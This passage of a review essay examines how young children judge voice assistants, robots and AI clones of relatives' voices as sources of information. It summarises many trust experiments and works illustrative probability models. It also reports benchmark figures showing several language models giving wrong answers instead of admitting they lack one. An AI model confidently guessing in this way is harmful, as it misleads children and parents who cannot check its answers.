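It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI speakers, because the accent, clear-sound and seen-speaker experiments and the films about confidence all used human voices. A child who can't hear that a voice is synthetic will probably respond to its accent and tone as she would to a person's, but one who can may discount them. The experiments on accent, confidence and clear sound also share the main limit of the two-informant task, so they don't show how much a local accent adds to a child's belief when she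 hears only one voice.

Synthetic voices would make these experiments easier to run. Kinzler and colleagues had to find bilingual women who could each read a story in two accents, and then check that adults didn't find one version more natural. With a speech model, researchers could keep the voice and the words the same and change only the accent, the tone or the background noise. They could play each child a single answer about wolves, ask whether the child believes it, and compare children who heard different versions.

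## Voice assistants and robots as informants

Most experiments on selective trust use people or puppets as informants. A child who asks Alexa about wolves usually knows she is talking to a device, and she may judge it differently than she would judge a person.

Danovitch and Alzahabi (2013) replaced the two people in the two-informant task with two computers, one of which had given right answers and the other wrong ones. According to Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *3- to 6-Year-Old Children’s Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants*, children aged three to five tended to believe the accurate computer about unfamiliar things. So preschoolers can consider a machine's past mistakes when deciding whether to trust it.

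Later researchers compared devices with people, because a child at home can ask either the speaker or a parent and seldom chooses between two computers. Some found that children prefer the device, and others found that they prefer the person. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions, the children's ages, who the person was, and whether the device had already made a mistake.

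### After a device has made mistakes

*Living in a digital ecology* reports an experiment in which Chinese researchers randomly assigned 180 preschoolers, about four years old on average, to a voice assistant, a robot or a human that was either accurate or inaccurate. Each child heard only one informant, as a child listening to a speaker in bed usually does. The children trusted the accurate assistant and robot to teach them new words and distrusted the inaccurate ones. They generally trusted the human, even after the human had been wrong.

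Hermes and colleagues describe preschoolers who kept believing a lone adult even after repeated mistakes. Children seem less forgiving of a lone device, and a four-year-old who notices her speaker's mistake may doubt it sooner than she would doubt an adult who made the same one.

Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, ran a similar experiment with 120 children aged three to five in Singapore. Each child watched a woman or Nao, a talking humanoid robot, name familiar objects such as a ball or a book, either correctly or incorrectly. According to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, the woman matched her movements to the robot's. An experimenter sat beside the child and asked the questions so the child wouldn't feel pressure to agree with the informant.

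The children trusted the accurate robot about as much as the accurate woman. When the informant had been inaccurate, the younger half, under about four years and seven months, trusted the robot less than the woman. The older half distrusted both about equally.

Corriveau and Harris found that three-year-olds kept trusting their own teacher after she misnamed a spoon. But the woman in Singapore wasn't the children's teacher, so young children's leniency can't be only loyalty to someone they know. It seems to be partly leniency towards people.

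Young children may excuse a person's mistake as deliberate more readily than a robot's. Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged three to six online videos of a human and a robot naming objects. The children tended to say that an inaccurate human had been wrong on purpose, but not that an inaccurate robot had. Someone who deliberately calls a ball a book presumably knows what a ball is and may be worth believing later, whereas a robot that calls it a book is probably just wrong.

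A child could also conclude that a person who gives wrong answers on purpose is unkind. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) compared accidental and deliberate mistakes. Over Zoom, 168 American children aged four to seven played a word-guessing game with either the robot Nao or a woman called Anne. In each of eight rounds, the child saw an odd object and three invented names, the partner suggested one of the names, and the child chose one. A bell or buzzer immediately signaled whether the choice was right.

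The partner's suggestions were right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each mistake, some partners said "oops I made a mistake". Others added that they were very sorry, and the rest gloated that they had told the child the wrong one.

| Round | The partner's suggestions so far | Children who followed the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 61–62% |
| 6 | 4 right, 1 wrong | 57–68% |
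| 7 | 4 right, 2 wrong | 25–43% |
| 8 | 4 right, 3 wrong | 18–25% |

The ranges cover groups of children with different partners. For rounds 7 and 8, they exclude the children whose human partner gloated. Only 7% and 11% of those children followed her.

A child choosing at random would follow the partner a third of the time. The children therefore trusted both partners before they knew anything about either, and they trusted the robot as much as the woman. They forgave one mistake, but their trust fell sharply after the second.

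By round 7, the partner had been right four times out of six, so a child who only kept a running count should have kept following its suggestions. The children seem instead to have noticed that the partner had changed. This is encouraging, because a talking toy's accuracy can also change suddenly. But the children in the game heard a buzzer after every mistake, and they would hear no such signal when a speaker at home gave a wrong answer.

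Apologies helped the robot more than the woman. Among the six- and seven-year-olds, the odds of following a robot that had apologised were about three times as high as those of following a woman who had. The estimate is very imprecise (1.1 to 10 times) and comes from an analysis that Flanagan and colleagues hadn't planned. They suggest that older children know people apologise out of politeness but don't expect a machine to, so they take the robot's apology as sincere.

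The robot in the game made another mistake after every apology, so any extra trust it gained by apologising was misplaced. A company can easily make an AI speaker apologise whenever a child corrects it, whether or not its next answer is any better.

### When the device is right and the person is wrong

In *People Do Not Always Know Best*, Baumann, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether Canadian children would rather learn names for new objects from a robot that had named familiar objects correctly or from a human who had named them incorrectly. Five-year-olds learned significantly more names from the robot, while three-year-olds accepted the human's names as often as the robot's.

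The robot, Nao, has a head, arms and legs, so the children might have been responding to its resemblance to a person. Baumann and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with new children and Cozmo, a robot that doesn't look human, and got the same result at both ages. In *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026), the informants used only gestures, and again the five-year-olds favoured the accurate robot while the three-year-olds hesitated.

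The three-year-olds may have split evenly because their preference for people offset the robot's advantage in accuracy. Baumann and colleagues favour this explanation. It also fits the Singapore result, where younger children were more lenient towards an inaccurate woman than towards an inaccurate robot.

Li and colleagues found a clearer preference among three-year-olds in a study with a voice assistant. They showed 90 Chinese children aged three to five and 30 adults videos of Xiaoai, the voice assistant on a Xiaomi speaker, and a woman called Yuanyuan. For half of the participants, Xiaoai was wrong about three familiar things, for example calling trousers shoes, and Yuanyuan was right. For the rest, the roles were reversed. All age groups then preferred to ask the accurate informant and accepted more of that informant's answers.

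The three-year-olds were less sensitive to accuracy than the older children, but only when the experimenter asked whom they trusted. When she asked what the object was called or what they should do, their answers didn't differ reliably from the older children's.

Li and colleagues made the task easier by having the experimenter tell the children beforehand which informant would be right and which would be wrong. The three-year-olds didn't have to work out that "shoes" was a mistake or remember who had made it. If this explains why they did better than the Canadian three-year-olds, hearing a parent say "the speaker gets things wrong sometimes" may help a young child more than hearing the mistakes. The children may also have chosen the accurate informant because an adult had just told them to expect good answers from it.

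How much a machine resembles a person may matter most to the youngest children. Brink and Wellman (2018), in *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots*, had 102 three-year-olds learn new words from pairs of robots or pairs of plain machines. The children trusted an accurate robot over an inaccurate one, more strongly when they thought the devices had something like a mind. According to *The Psychologist*, evidence of accuracy alone was not enough for this age group.

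This is harder to reconcile with *Living in a digital ecology*, in which three- and four-year-olds responded to a voice assistant's accuracy. A voice assistant has no face, but its speech may be enough for children to see it as someone who knows things. Flanagan and colleagues found that children trusted the robot Nao more if they believed it knew the answers to a lot of questions, but they found no link between trust and the belief that Nao could think or tell good from bad.

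### Choosing before anyone has been wrong

When neither the device nor the person has a better record, children have to rely on what they expect of each. *Children's Trust in Technological and Human Informants* (Noles, Danovitch and Shafto, 2015) measured these expectations in 20 four-year-olds, 20 five-year-olds and 21 university students.

An experimenter typed questions about animals into two windows on a laptop. She told the children that one window was a computer program that searched the internet for answers, and that the other was a live video chat with a person in another city. The program showed a spinning hourglass for five seconds and then a picture. In the other window, a man looked down for five seconds and then held up a picture. Each got three of four easy questions right, so the children knew that both could make mistakes. The children then chose which one to ask about unfamiliar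 animals, such as where pangolins sleep, and which to believe when their answers conflicted.

| How often participants chose the internet program | Ask | Endorse |
|---|---|---|
| Age 4 | 28% | 40% |
| Age 5 | 45% | 68% |
| Adults | 95% | 67% |

The four-year-olds preferred to ask the man. The five-year-olds had no preference about whom to ask but were more likely to believe the program. Adults nearly always chose to search the internet but were much less sure that its answer was right. These results come from only three questions of each type per person, and neither informant spoke, so they may not apply to a voice assistant.

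Li and colleagues found a similar change with age in an experiment where Xiaoai and Yuanyuan had no record of right or wrong answers. They tested 30 four-year-olds, 30 five-year-olds, 30 six-year-olds and 30 adults. The six-year-olds asked and believed the voice assistant more often than the younger children did, and the adults did so more often than the six-year-olds. The experimenter told every child that both informants knew the answer, so the older children can't have preferred the assistant because they suspected Yuanyuan didn't know.

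#### What the question is about

Older children don't prefer voice assistants for everything. *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2022) reports two studies, each with 40 children aged four and five and 40 aged seven and eight. In one study, the children judged answers given by a voice assistant and a human. In the other, they chose which of the two to ask.

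In both studies, older children relied more than younger ones on the assistant for facts. They also relied more on the human, who was the experimenter's friend, for personal information about the experimenter. The children tended to remember the statements they had believed, so a child who accepts a wrong answer may remember it.

Li and colleagues criticise both designs. In the first, the assistant and the human gave identical answers, and young children may say yes to whatever they hear. In the second, neither informant gave an answer, so the study couldn't show how children respond to one. In their own experiments, each child got either questions about the names of made-up objects or questions about the customs of a made-up people, such as what to wear to a festival. Children and adults were slightly less willing to ask the assistant about customs than about names (d = 0.14), but the type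 of question did not reliably affect whose answer they accepted.

The effect was probably larger in Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch's studies because a friend is obviously more likely than a voice assistant to know what the experimenter likes. Yuanyuan, by contrast, had no more reason than Xiaoai to know about an imaginary festival.

Whether wolves live in the woods behind the house is a question of fact, which older children tend to take to a device. But people who live nearby may well give a more accurate answer than a language model, and a child would have to realise this to see that a neighbour is the better informant. None of these studies included questions about local facts.

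#### Who the person is

Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 310 American children aged four to six in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*. The children preferred to put science questions to a voice assistant rather than to another child or a teacher, and they were more likely to favour its explanations.

The researchers tested the children over Zoom. Each child first said which of Alexa, Siri and Google Home they knew most about, and the researchers used that assistant for the rest of the session. The first experiment, with 143 children, compared it with "a child like you". The second, with 167, compared it with a teacher from the child's school. The experimenter asked which of the two the child would ask about rain, fish, aeroplanes, electric lights and plants. The experimenter then read out an explanation from each informant and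 asked which one the child liked.

An earlier study found almost the opposite. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why kids don't trust Alexa*, Danovitch and two colleagues asked Chinese children aged five to eight questions such as how many days Mars takes to go round the sun. The internet's answer was 600 and their teacher's was 700; the correct answer is 687. The children overwhelmingly sided with the teacher. They even preferred other children's answers to the internet's, although they were aware that their friends knew no more than they did.

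The two studies differed in which informant was more familiar to the children. Danovitch attributes the Chinese result to the children's strong relationship with their teacher, and to the internet being hard for a child to picture. Haber and colleagues instead used the device each child knew best, with a photograph of it, and a picture of a teacher the child had no particular reason to recognise. They acknowledge this imbalance, and add that the children may have thought the study was about the devices and felt they should pick them.

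In Haber and colleagues' study, four-year-olds preferred a device they knew to a teacher they didn't, which doesn't show that they trust Alexa more than their own teachers. The children in Corriveau and Harris's study also preferred a teacher they knew to one they didn't, so familiarity alone could account for much of the preference. Haber and colleagues object that if familiarity were the whole explanation, children would also prefer devices for personal questions, and Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch found that they don't. But a child could prefer familiar informants in general and still see that a device can't know what the experimenter's friend likes.

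The wording of the last question matters too, because a child who likes what Alexa said about fish may not believe it. The experimenter also read out both explanations, so the children never heard the assistant's voice.

Haber and colleagues also tested whether children care how good an explanation is. Half the children heard real explanations from the assistant, such as that it rains because clouds fill with water and get too heavy, and circular ones from the human, such as that it rains because "water falls from the sky and gets us wet". For the other half, the human gave the real explanations.

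Children rated the assistant's explanations as good even when they were circular, but only about half the children called the teacher's circular explanations good. Haber and colleagues conclude that children seem to ignore the quality of a voice assistant's explanations. They think children may see the assistant as a tool that delivers information, and so may not take a poor answer as a sign that it knows little.

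This conclusion goes a little too far. In the experiment with the teacher, children were more likely to favour the assistant across the five topics when it gave the real explanations. When the teacher gave the real explanations, the children were evenly split over which of the two was better at answering science questions. So they noticed the quality of the explanations but were more lenient towards the device. The circular explanations were also true, so the children weren't accepting false claims.

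#### Why age can work in either direction

In the studies by Noles, Li, and Girouard-Hallam and their colleagues, older children favoured the device more than younger children did, at least for facts. In two other studies, older children favoured people more. In the study by Haber and colleagues, six-year-olds preferred the teacher more than four-year-olds did, and PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* reports that in the study by Stower and colleagues, younger children favoured the robot, while older children increasingly favoured the human.

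Stower and colleagues' youngest children may have chosen the robot because they liked it. Children in the study preferred the robot's company whether or not it was accurate, and they leaned towards its names when both informants were accurate. Younger children rely more on general impressions of an informant, so a fun robot could seem a good source of words. Six-year-olds in Haber and colleagues' study had a different reason to change, as they probably had a better idea of what a teacher knows than four-year-olds did. Haber and colleagues point out that four-year-olds haven't started kindergarten and may know little about classroom teachers.

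As children get older, they therefore seem to gain better reasons for choosing an informant, and these can favour either people or machines. They learn that the internet holds a lot of facts, that a friend knows personal things and that teachers explain science. They also give more weight to mistakes, which is the most consistent finding across these studies.

#### What children are used to

Children's experience of devices has changed quickly, which may explain some differences between older and newer studies. Li and colleagues cite a Common Sense Media figure that only 9% of American children aged eight and under had a smart speaker at home in 2017. Haber and colleagues give a later figure of 41%. Noles and colleagues published their study in 2015, and Li and Yow collected their data in 2017 and 2018, so many of the children in these two studies had probably never talked to a voice assistant.

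The direct evidence that experience with voice assistants matters is mixed. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch found no link between children's choices and whether their families had a voice assistant. Li and colleagues didn't ask about children's experience with assistants. Haber and colleagues left out two children who didn't know any assistant, so they couldn't compare children with and without experience.

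It is also unclear whether daily use would make a child more or less trusting, since it gives her more chances both to catch mistakes and to hear right answers.

### How children test a device

Some children test a device's limits. Danovitch's son, then four, asked Siri what colour shirt he was wearing, according to MIT Technology Review. Silvia Lovato of Northwestern University found that American children of about five to eight asked voice assistants many questions to see how reliable the assistants were. Questions about fantasy creatures were especially popular.

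In *Ask Me Anything*, Vahedian Movahed and Martin (2025) saw the same strategy among older pupils using a typed chatbot. They built it to answer questions on astronomy, dinosaurs or shoes, and let 63 American pupils use it, 23 of them in first grade (about seven years old) and the rest aged 12 to 14. A seventh-grader who already knew how big a T. rex was and which dinosaur could fly asked the chatbot both questions. When it answered correctly, she concluded that she could rely on it.

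Checking answers to familiar questions is a sensible way to test a person. Someone who knows a lot about familiar dinosaurs probably knows something about obscure ones, and will often say so when she doesn't. But a chatbot can be almost perfect on common questions and much worse on rare ones, and the questions a child can check are mostly common. The chatbot in this study ran on a model from before 2023. Newer models make far fewer mistakes on common questions, so a child would now be even less likely to notice that a chatbot is unreliable.

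The shirt question is a better test because a device without a camera can't detect the shirt's colour. If it names a colour anyway, the child learns that its answers can be guesses.

### When a device says it doesn't know

Young children don't necessarily trust a device more for saying it doesn't know, even though that is useful information. Voice assistants often answered "I don't know" to questions about Santa Claus or the tooth fairy, and according to MIT Technology Review this made them seem less trustworthy to children. Other researchers found that children get frustrated when a speaker can't answer, and rephrase the question to try to get an answer.

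Children are often right to prefer an informant who knows, as the preschoolers Koenig and Harris studied did. But when nobody could know the answer, an informant who admits this is better. Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil (2016) called this "virtuous ignorance" and found that children recognise it in human experts only from about the age of nine.

In *Is it OK if Alexa doesn't know?*, Girouard-Hallam, Williams-Gant and colleagues tested whether children give smart speakers credit for admitting that they don't know an answer. They asked 124 American children aged 5 to 12 and 115 of their parents to compare pairs of speakers. An experimenter read out a question, and one speaker gave an exact answer in an automated female voice. The other said that it didn't know, because the question had no precise answer. The participant then chose the better speaker.

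Eight of the twelve questions had no knowable answer. Four of these asked for impossible counts, such as the number of leaves on all the trees in the world, to which the first speaker answered exactly 809,343,573,353,235. The other four were about the future, such as the most popular boys' name three years from now. The remaining four questions could be answered, such as how many keys a piano has.

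Younger children more often chose the speaker that gave an exact answer, whether or not one was possible. By the age of eight, most children preferred the speaker that said it didn't know on questions about the future, but they didn't consistently prefer it on questions that asked for impossible counts until they were ten. Adults preferred it on both kinds of question. On questions that did have answers, children of all ages preferred the speaker that gave one, choosing it more than three-quarters of the time.

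Children seem to learn the limits of what people can know in a different order from the limits of what computers can know. In Kominsky and colleagues' experiments, children accepted "I don't know" from human experts at a younger age for impossible counts than for questions about the future. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues suggest that children expect a computer to be extremely good with numbers but no better than a person at predicting the future. A fifteen-digit count of leaves may sound to them like something a computer would know.

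Children who had used smart speakers were more likely to prefer exact answers to impossible questions, particularly at older ages. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues think these children may have used their speakers as calculators or for homework, and so learned to expect an answer to everything. The researchers didn't assign anybody to use a speaker, so other differences between families who buy them and families who don't may also explain the result.

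The youngest children in this study were five, so it doesn't cover three- and four-year-olds, who make up much of the audience for bedtime stories. These younger children would presumably do no better, because the preference for admitting ignorance grew steadily with age.

The study also leaves out the most common case at home, where a question has an answer but the device doesn't have it. For example, somebody knows whether there are wolves in the woods, but a language model in a toy may have no information about those woods. In the study, when a question had an answer, the speaker that gave one was always right or at least plausible, so children had good reason to choose it. Researchers could instead have one speaker say that no wolves live there and another say that it doesn't know but the child's mother might. Neither the child nor the speakers could check, so children who judged the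 first speaker better would be rewarding a guess.

A speaker that can't answer a question could also send its owner the answer later if it finds one. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues mention that Amazon tested this feature in Alexa. A child might be more patient with "I don't know yet" than with "I don't know".

### How often current models guess

Older voice assistants searched for an answer and often replied that they hadn't found one. A language model can produce a plausible answer to almost any question, so whether it replies that it doesn't know depends largely on how its developer trained it and what instructions the product's maker gives it.

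Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience. It takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The firm calls this share the hallucination rate. These are its results from autumn 2026:

| Model | Developer | Guessed when it lacked the answer |
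|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

The effort setting controls how much work a model puts into an answer. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

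Suppose a child asks 20 questions that the model can't answer correctly. If it guesses 59% of the time, she hears about 12 wrong answers and "I don't know" about eight times. If it guesses 4% of the time, she hears about one wrong answer and "I don't know" about 19 times.

These percentages don't measure how often a model is wrong overall. A model that can answer more questions correctly could guess at a larger share of the rest and still make fewer mistakes in total. The test is also meant to be difficult, and most of a four-year-old's questions are easier. A talking toy may run a smaller and cheaper model than these, or its maker may have set the model to send children to a parent when an answer is uncertain.

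Still, the models differ greatly in ways a child can't hear. Two toys could speak in the same pleasant voice while one guesses ten times as often as the other. Judging by Girouard-Hallam and colleagues' results, a six-year-old who compared them might well decide that the one that guesses more often is the better toy.

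## When a machine speaks in a relative's voice

Three- and four-year-olds can lose trust in a voice assistant that gives wrong answers, but three-year-olds kept trusting their teacher after she misnamed a spoon. A clone of a relative's voice combines the two cases, because its answers come from a device but sound like someone the child has trusted all her life.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether children believe a clone of their own parent's or grandparent's voice. Any prediction is therefore an inference from how adults react to cloned voices and how children react to real people and ordinary devices.

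The closest study with children is a medical trial planned at a hospital in Adıyaman, Turkey, for 90 children aged 3 to 12 having their tonsils and adenoids removed. According to Tundra Space's *AI-Generated Maternal Voice Storytelling During Pediatric Adenotonsillectomy* (2026), an entry in a directory of clinical trials, one group would hear stories in an AI copy of their mother's voice, another would hear instrumental music, and the third would wear silent headphones. The researchers planned to measure stress, how much anaesthetic the children needed, and emergence delirium, a confused state some children go through as they wake up. All the children would receive a sedative before the stories began, so the trial could show whether the copy calms them but not whether they believe what it tells them.

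Real recordings of parents do seem to comfort children. In Avighgan, Ghaljaei and colleagues' *The Effectiveness of Mother's Recorded Voice on the Pain and Anxiety*, children who heard their mother's recorded voice had an average pain score of 2.35 half an hour after surgery, compared with 4.9 for the other children. In a Korean study, *부모의 목소리 녹음을 통한 그림책 읽어주기가 유치원 방과후과정 학급 유아의 읽기 흥미*, 24 kindergarten children aged three and four listened for 14 weeks to picture books their parents had recorded. Their interest in reading rose, though some of the increase may have come from being 14 weeks older. A parent's voice seems to keep some of its effect when played through a device. But these parents had really said the words, so children who believed they were hearing their parents were right.

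강, 최 and colleagues (2025), in *Voice AI 기반 오디오북의 부모 수용성 비교 연구*, had 73 Korean parents compare audiobooks in a standard synthetic voice with audiobooks in an AI voice that imitated a parent. The parents expected more benefit from the imitated voice and were more inclined to use it, and some described children becoming more emotionally absorbed.

StoryBee, a company that sells bedtime stories read in cloned voices, makes two different claims about whether children notice. Its *Daddy, can you read me a story tonight?* says some children notice that it isn't really their parent reading and some don't. Its *Voice Cloning* tells a travelling father, "Your daughter does not know the difference." Both are advertising, but the first claim sounds more plausible.

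### How adults react to clones of people they know

In *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of adults who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people then rated recordings and clones of their own voice and their friend's for trustworthiness, competence, attractiveness and dominance. Another 47 adults, who knew none of the speakers, rated the same voices.

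People who knew the speaker rated the clones about the same as the recordings, or lower, for trustworthiness, competence and attractiveness, while strangers tended to rate the clones higher. In Lavan and colleagues' study, listeners who didn't know the speakers also found clones no less trustworthy than real voices. Rosi and colleagues suggest that speech software smooths out a person's accent and manner, which brings the voice closer to what most listeners prefer.

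Among people who knew the speaker, those who thought a clone sounded more like the original also rated it higher on every quality. They seem to have compared the clone with the voice they remembered and marked it down for the differences. If so, adults should warm to clones of their friends' voices as the software improves.

A four-year-old knows her grandmother's voice well, but she is worse than adults at hearing small differences in pitch. She may miss the flaws in a cloned voice that put the adults off and still enjoy the smoothing that strangers liked. If so, she might find the clone at least as pleasant and trustworthy as her real grandmother.

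According to *Behind a Voice There is a Speaker*, a paper on how people hear emotion in speech, what listeners know about a speaker affects how trustworthy the voice sounds more than recognising the voice does, and recognition alone doesn't make it sound more trustworthy. In an experiment it describes, people learned to recognise voices while reading short descriptions of the speakers, and they rated the voices with flattering descriptions as more trustworthy than the others. A child knows many things about her grandmother, mostly good, and almost nothing about the person whose voice was used for Alexa.

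Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026), in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, asked whether what a child knows about a person carries over when that person's voice comes from a new body. They distinguish three effects. If a toy bear spoke in Grandma's voice, the weakest effect would be that the voice makes the child think of Grandma. A stronger effect would be that the child thinks the bear is kind because Grandma is kind. The strongest would be that the child treats the bear as having Grandma's whole personality.

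Kuch and colleagues tested adults with an animated character on a screen. Participants first rated a real person they knew from memory. They then watched the character speak in a clone of that person's voice and in a clone of an unfamiliar voice, and rated the character each time. The character's appearance and words stayed the same. For each quality, the researchers calculated

distance = | rating of the real person − rating of the character |

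If a student rates her lecturer 6 for likability, and the character 4 with the lecturer's voice and 3 with the unfamiliar one, the character's ratings are 2 and 3 points below the lecturer's. The familiar voice has brought the character one point closer to the lecturer.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 17 students | 65 members of online communities |
| Familiar voice | Their lecturer | An online content creator they followed |
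| Length of speech | About 14 seconds | About 43 seconds |
| Ratings reliably closer to the real person | Likability, agreeableness | Extraversion |
| No reliable difference | Competence, the other four personality traits | Likability, competence, trust, the other four personality traits |

The effects were small. In the first study, the average distance for likability fell from 2.56 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. In the second, the distance for extraversion fell from 1.19 to 1.02, but this drop may be due to chance, because Kuch and colleagues tested eight ratings without correcting for the number of tests. If the voice had no effect and the ratings were independent, at least one would pass the usual 5% significance threshold about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34).

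Neither effect from the first study reappeared in the second. Kuch and colleagues conclude that the familiar voice reminded people of its owner but carried over little of the owner's personality. In the second study's written comments, people mentioned recognising the voice 17 times, often while pointing out how it differed from the original. They also complained about the character's stiff face, whichever voice it had.

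The result for trust is weaker than it sounds. Only the second study measured trust, and it tested whether people's trust in the character moved closer to their trust in the creator, not whether they believed what the character said. With 65 people, the study had a good chance of detecting only effects of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. A confident manner has an effect of about that size on four- and five-year-olds, so the study could easily have missed a slightly smaller effect from a familiar voice.

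### Why children may react differently

Kuch and colleagues think the visible character made people notice that the voice and body didn't match, and they say the results may differ when people hear only a voice, as a child does with a bedside speaker. They cite a study of telephone scams in which cloned familiar voices could still persuade people in emotionally charged situations despite technical flaws.

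Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) describes such a case. A man phoned Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California, said that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, and played a short recording of the daughter's panicked voice. Del Mastro wired him $5,400. Her 37-year-old daughter was at work. One case can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that knowing a voice for decades may not protect a frightened listener. The listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study were calmer and didn't know the speakers, and they also mostly mistook a clone for the real person.

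A grandmother also matters more to a four-year-old than a lecturer does to a student, and Kuch and colleagues say the effects may differ for family members. The adults heard less than a minute of speech, while a child might hear a grandmother's cloned voice for 20 minutes every night.

The adults could judge what the character said as well as how it sounded. When they commented on distrust, they mostly mentioned statements they thought were false and hardly ever the use of a familiar voice. A child who asks about wolves because she doesn't know the answer can't check the reply this way. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher, told Nautilus that a voice resembling the listener's own persuades most when people have no other way to evaluate what they hear. *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices* (Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff, 2025) found that adults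 trust voices like their own more. Both findings concern adults hearing voices similar to their own, so they only hint at how a familiar voice affects a child.

Other differences could make a child less likely to trust the voice. Three-year-olds were less likely to believe an adult they could only hear than one they could also see. Preschoolers also often play pretend, so a child who hears Grandma's voice coming from a bear may treat it as a game and believe none of it. Overall, though, a child who hears a loved one's voice in the dark seems more likely to trust it than the adults in these studies were to trust an animated stranger.

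### How trust passes from Grandma to the speaker

A child may not be sure whether she is listening to her grandmother. Let p be the probability she gives to its being Grandma. She expects Grandma to be right 95% of the time, like the teacher in the earlier running count. She has no idea how accurate a machine is, so she gives it 50%, as she would a stranger. The accuracy she should expect from the voice is then

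expected accuracy = p × 0.95 + (1 − p) × 0.5

| How sure she is that it's Grandma (p) | Accuracy she expects |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 90% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 72.5% |
| 10% | 54.5% |

These numbers are an illustration, but whatever values are used, the formula leaves out the speaker's real accuracy. If the speaker is right 80% of the time on questions the child can't check, a child who is 90% sure that it's Grandma trusts it about ten percentage points too much. That extra trust comes from answers the child's grandmother gave over several years.

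A child who is only 10% sure that she is hearing Grandma trusts the same speaker about 25 percentage points too little. Doubt alone doesn't make her well calibrated. She also needs some idea of how often the machine is right. If she knew that it was right 80% of the time, she would expect the speaker to be right 81.5% of the time, which is nearly correct.

The probability p concerns whose words the child is hearing, and she can be mistaken about that even if she knows Grandma isn't in the room. She might think it's a phone call. StoryBee says that older children usually know that a cloned parent is "a recording", but a child who believes this is still mistaken about whose words they are. If Grandma had recorded the sentence about wolves, it would be Grandma's opinion, and the child would be right to give it 95%. Children are used to recordings, such as audiobooks and videos of themselves,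 so this may be the most common mistake among those who notice that something is different.

### Who gets the blame when the clone is wrong

Suppose the child finds out that the answer about the wolves was wrong. If she is certain she heard Grandma, she can only count the mistake against Grandma. If she has some doubt, the mistake is also evidence about who was speaking, because Grandma is rarely wrong. For a child who was 90% sure, the probability that it was Grandma becomes

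(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.045 / 0.095 = 0.47

After one mistake, the child is only about half as confident that the speaker is Grandma. She could then count about half a mistake against her grandmother and the rest against the machine. If the speaker keeps making mistakes, she soon becomes almost certain that it isn't Grandma, and later mistakes count very little against her grandmother. The table assumes that Grandma starts with 20 right answers and one wrong one, and it counts only the speaker's mistakes.

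| Mistakes the child discovers | Trust in Grandma if the child is certain it's her | Trust in Grandma if the child is 90% sure at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 91% | 93% |
| 5 | 77% | 93% |

If a child starts with a small doubt that the speaker is Grandma, her trust in her real grandmother stays almost intact. Four-year-olds don't do this arithmetic, and right answers between the wrong ones would make a child more confident again that the speaker is Grandma. But the calculation suggests that a child needs to know that a machine can copy a voice before she can blame the machine instead of her grandmother.

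When an AI speaker that sounds like Grandma gets something wrong, a child might blame Grandma, perhaps telling her on the phone that she was wrong about wolves. A parent who overhears the mistake can influence whom the child blames by saying "the speaker got that wrong, and Grandma didn't say it" rather than "Grandma got that wrong." Families who call the device Grandma because it's easier may find this harder to explain.

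### What to expect at different ages

The experiments with familiar teachers and with devices suggest how a child's reaction may change as she gets older. These are predictions that nobody has tested:

| Age | At first | After obvious mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Believes the voice as she would believe Grandma | Probably goes on believing it, and Grandma loses little |
| 4 | Believes the voice | Trusts it less, and some of the doubt may spread to Grandma |
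| 5 | Believes the voice | Stops believing it, and may also doubt Grandma if she thinks Grandma was speaking |
| 6 to 8 | May realise from the situation that it's a device, and believe it on facts for that reason | Probably blames the device if she has realised this |

Three-year-olds are the most likely to keep accepting wrong answers. Five-year-olds are better at noticing mistakes, but they largely stopped trusting even their own teacher after four of them. If they react the same way to a clone of their grandmother's voice, a product meant to bring them closer to her could damage their trust in her. Her best protection may be that a five-year-old who knows voices can be copied can work out that the mistakes weren't hers.

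The problem for older children is that they may still believe a cloned voice after they realize Grandma isn't the one speaking. Children aged six to ten couldn't tell AI-made texts and pictures from a teacher's, so a six-year-old probably has to work out from the situation that the voice comes from a machine. Once she does, she may have a second reason to believe its answer about the wolves, because she thinks devices are good at facts.

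Researchers could fairly easily test whether a cloned voice's mistakes make children trust the real person less. Two groups of children would hear a speaker misname familiar objects, one group in a clone of their own grandmother's voice and the other in an unfamiliar synthetic voice. Later, each child's real grandmother and a stranger would give conflicting names for new objects. If children in the first group sided with their grandmother less often, the clone's mistakes must have reduced their trust in her. Afterwards, the researchers would have to explain to the children that Grandma had done nothing wrong and check that the children understood.

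### From believing to acting

Believing a wrong answer about wolves does a child little harm, but going somewhere because a voice told her to could put her in serious danger. No study has tested how children react to a cloned voice that asks them to do something. The closest evidence comes from studies of how children respond to unfamiliar adults.

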